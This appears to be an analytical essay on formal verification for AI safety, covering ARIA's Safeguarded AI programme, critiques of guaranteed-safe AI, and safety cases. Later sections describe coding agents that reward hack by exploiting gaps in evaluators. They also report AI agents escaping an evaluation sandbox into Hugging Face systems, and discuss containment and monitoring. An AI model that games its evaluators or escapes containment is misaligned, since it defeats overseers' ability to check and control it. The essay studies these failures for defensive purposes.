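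Its contributors expect the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they give three answers. One is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for *n* steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the real system should be safe with probability at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

This is correct, but it requires a very accurate model. If a controller makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in 1,000, the guarantee falls to 37% after 100 seconds. To guarantee 99% over a year of continuous operation, someone has to justify an ε of about three in 100 billion.

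Another answer is that an AI system is dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. But the system's knowledge may be stored in a network that nobody can inspect. A proof of safety also has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

Every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to build one, but it isn't evidence that the model is correct.

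### What ARIA changed

David Dalrymple took the idea to ARIA, a British government research agency, where he directed the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

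Much of that plan has changed. In November 2025 ARIA ended its search for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected nobody, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills soon. The programme then moved the £18 million set aside for this work to general tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

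Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with secure software. Energy grids, medical devices and transport remain targets for when the tools are more mature.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and to the failure of its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. It doesn't report any failed attempt to build the world models. Existing projects on physical systems are continuing, including one whose researchers interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Still, the programme has moved to a field where the model gap is comparatively small, because much of the environment that software runs in is other software. The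 programme runs until the end of 2027, so its main results are still to come.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification won't provide strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. His argument has four premises:

1. Proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model.
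2. The most serious AI threats involve bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely.
3. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail.
4. Advances in AI won't remove these obstacles until it is too late.

Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as an example of how proofs about software leave out the physical world. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from roughly 50% to 40%.

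Steve Omohundro, who contributed to the guaranteed-safe paper, replied that engineers' models can be very good. People have built millions of bridges using known design rules, and many have lasted for centuries. Engineers could write those rules in Lean and have a computer check that each new design follows them. Another commenter objected that the rules work because the engineers who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably won't withstand powerful adversaries, and said this was why designs need proofs against every attack by a specified class of attackers. But people have to specify that class, and they can leave something out.

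The discussion then turned to the ship that lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people, and to whether anyone could have proved that it wouldn't lose power. A commenter pointed out that such a proof is impossible at the level of basic physics but trivial for a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Omohundro answered that engineers can't prevent all physical failures but can limit their probability and the damage they do. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Dickson says he would find claims about rough failure rates much more reasonable than claims about guarantees.

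*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests proving that the risk from any DNA sequence a machine is asked to make stays below a set limit. Dickson argues that precisely predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading project simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Another critic also says, in the recorded talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the necessary biology is far beyond the state of the art.

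A commenter on Dickson's essay called this objection a straw man because the paper also makes a much narrower proposal, a machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Given a list of forbidden sequences, that is mostly a question about strings of letters, which a proof can settle. But the paper makes the broad proposal too, and Dickson's objection defeats it. Omohundro himself said that deciding which DNA is safe isn't among the achievable goals he is proposing. The narrow proposal doesn't cover harmful sequences that nobody has listed, including any new ones a capable AI might invent.

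Social harm is even harder to model. Dickson asks how a model could determine whether a chatbot's answer will mislead people, when the recipient might put it in a speech or email it to anyone in the world. A genuine photograph can also mislead when somebody shows it out of context, so it is unclear even how to specify this harm. The paper's concession about social phenomena seems to prove him right on this point.

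Harm to other software raises a similar problem. One commenter, who supports programs that carry their own proofs, asked how to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The requests that trigger it may look harmless, and the proof checker doesn't have the code of every server on the internet.

*Starting conditions.* A project at Google mapped about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require about a million times as much. Dickson complains that the guaranteed-safe paper mentions the problem of measuring starting conditions only in a footnote and offers no solution. The footnote does suggest inferring the conditions from data and making cautious allowance for what remains unknown, but it doesn't explain how.

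A verifier can sometimes do without a measurement by checking every possible value, such as every strength with which a driver might brake. But it may then be unable to prove anything, as happened with the Arduino programs that failed verification because the model allowed impossible sensor readings. Similarly, if a model includes every way that people sometimes respond to a chatbot's answer, hardly any answer will be provably harmless.

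In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The AI agents' work on the xv6 proof suggests that he was right to expect proofs to become much easier to produce. This weakens Dickson's fourth premise as it applies to software. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't improve the model of a human body, so Dickson's other premises are largely unaffected.

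### Three things a proof can be about

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "guarantee", which people use for theorems about quite different things. Take a driverless car with a network that decides when to brake:

| What the theorem is about | Example | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| The network's outputs on stated inputs | The network outputs "brake" whenever the measured distance is at most 27 metres and the speed is between 20 and 30 m/s | The measurements are right |
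| The ordinary software around the network | When the network outputs "brake", the software never powers the motor | The compiler, the processor and the wiring work |
| Effects in the world | The car never hits a pedestrian | A model of the car, the road, other drivers and pedestrians |

*Outputs.* A trained network is a fixed formula, so people can prove things about it. Here is a tiny one, which brakes if *y* is positive:

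> h₁ = max(0, 40 − distance)
>
> h₂ = max(0, speed − 10)
>
> y = h₁ + h₂ − 15

For distances from 0 to 27 metres, h₁ is between 13 and 40. For speeds from 20 to 30 m/s, h₂ is between 10 and 20. So *y* is between 8 and 45, and the network brakes for all of these infinitely many inputs.

The same calculation works for larger networks, but its ranges grow wider with each layer because it ignores how the parts depend on each other. For instance, if *a* lies between 0 and 1, *a* − *a* is always 0, but the calculation gives a range of −1 to 1. Specifying the inputs can be an even bigger problem, because nobody has a formula for "every camera image that contains a pedestrian". An engineer can write a formula for the set of images that differ only slightly from a given photograph, but that set may not include a pedestrian in a different coat.

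Ammann thinks direct proofs may be impractical for neural networks that control machinery, and recommends neural certificates instead. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system, and that number must keep falling as the system runs. Training can search for a suitable function, which a small, trusted program then checks. Suppose the number is the distance between a room's temperature and its target, and the program confirms that it shrinks by at least 10% at every step. After 22 steps, less than a tenth of the original error is left. The certificate still depends on a model of how the room heats up.

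For a chatbot, even stating the theorem to be proved is hard. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rule "never give harmful advice" requires a very detailed world model. The weaker rule "never give advice that you believe to be harmful" requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network, which nobody has for black-box models.

*Surrounding software.* Proofs have achieved most for the software around the network, because it is ordinary code and the theorem can hold whatever the network outputs. Ammann cites a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. The Nucleus theorems about labels are a more modest example from software for AI agents. Moon and Varshney (2026) acknowledge in *Containment Verification* that even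 a proved guarantee of this kind can fail through bugs in the language runtime, operating system, sandbox or hardware, effects that bypass the modelled interface, or faults in the policy, the verifier and the other parts the proof relies on.

Such theorems also don't cover the content of a permitted action. If an agent is allowed to send email, the software can prove that each message goes to an approved address, but the message may still contain a lie.

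Engineers have proved that controllers keep robots and vehicles in safe states relative to a model, and runtime monitors can detect some departures from that model. In 2024 Dickson wrote that no engineered system had a formal guarantee about its behaviour in the physical world. In Ammann's 2026 plan, certified control of grids and medical devices is still a goal.

### When an AI system searches for the gaps

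In the cases so far, the formal model was wrong by accident. An AI coding agent makes the problem worse because it tries many programs and keeps those the evaluator accepts. Krentsel and colleagues argue that such an agent will tend to find the gaps that a fixed evaluator leaves open. In their example, a key-value store became six times faster by regenerating the benchmark's values instead of storing them.

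Suppose one in 10,000 candidate programs cheats in a way that the evaluator can't detect. A programmer who writes a single program will almost certainly not write that one. An agent that tries 50,000 independent candidates will come across at least one cheat with a probability of

> 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If cheating produces the highest score, the agent's search will select it. Error rates from honest work poorly predict what a search will find, as was the case with the false proof that passed two Lean checkers.

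Krentsel and colleagues call this reward hacking only if the program wins *because* it exploits a gap. An agent that removes the locks keeping two threads apart to gain speed, and wins because the test workload never makes the threads collide, is reward hacking, whereas a lock that a programmer forgets and the tests miss is an ordinary bug. Extra reviewing agents may not help if they work from the same incomplete requirements and model. They propose that people use evidence from deployment to revise the requirements, the model or the evaluator, and then run the agent again.

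An agent's actions can also make a true assumption false. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from the sandbox of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation was based on the assumption that the agents couldn't reach the outside world.

As a partial answer, Dalrymple says in the 2025 interview with ARIA that a proof checker is much harder to "reward hack" than a set of tests, because the program has to be correct in every case. A proof checker would have stopped the key-value cheat if the specification had required each read to return the last value written, whatever that value was. But an agent rewarded for speed might then keep all the data in memory and lose it in a power cut. The proof would still succeed unless the specification also required the data to survive a restart. If the checker itself has a bug,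 as Lean's did that summer, the agent's search may find that too.

The guaranteed-safe paper also suggests writing specifications that a system can satisfy completely. If the key-value store needs only 100,000 operations a second, an agent that has reached this target gains nothing by going faster. This should remove much of the incentive to cheat, but if no honest program can reach the target, only programs that cheat will pass.

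An agent looks for gaps in its specification that raise its score. Most omissions would bring it no benefit, so a long list of them doesn't by itself mean a high risk. Krentsel and colleagues support their argument with individual cases, which establish that the problem is real but not how often it occurs.

The argument also applies to world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and a simpler symbolic version for proofs. It cites research in which the error of the simplified version can be measured. That would be real progress, but the error has to be small in the situations the agent chooses. Imagine a learned driving model that is right in 999 of 1,000 situations but treats a certain kind of hedge as open road. A planner that searches for the fastest approved route will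 choose one through that hedge whenever it is a shortcut. The ε in the earlier formula is then close to 1 on those routes, even though the model's average error is one in 1,000. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't show that a world model is safe to use.

### Developers' safety cases

A developer who can't prove that an AI system is safe can still argue that it is safe enough to deploy. An assurance case with this main claim is called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems is still new.

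OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. A safety case based on those evaluations would have missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access.

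In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. The announcement followed the Hugging Face break-in and signs that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks to harden its research environments and have testers attack them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its largest planned run was to wait for evidence from smaller training runs and evaluations.

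All of this evidence comes from observation and testing. The use of smaller runs also adds an assumption, that a larger model will behave like the smaller ones in the respects that matter. If OpenAI or another developer wanted theorems in its safety case, they would fit some claims better than others:

| Claim | Evidence that OpenAI described | What a theorem could add |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't get out of its training environment | Hardening, and attacks by testers | A proof about the isolation software, on the assumption that the hardware works |
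| Monitoring will catch harmful actions | Expanded monitoring, including of whole sequences of actions | A proof that every action reaches the monitor, though not that the monitor will recognise harm |
| The model won't attempt anything harmful | Evaluations and smaller training runs | Very little, until somebody can state "harmful" formally |

The containment claim is the best one to start with because it is about ordinary software and matters even if the model attempts to escape.
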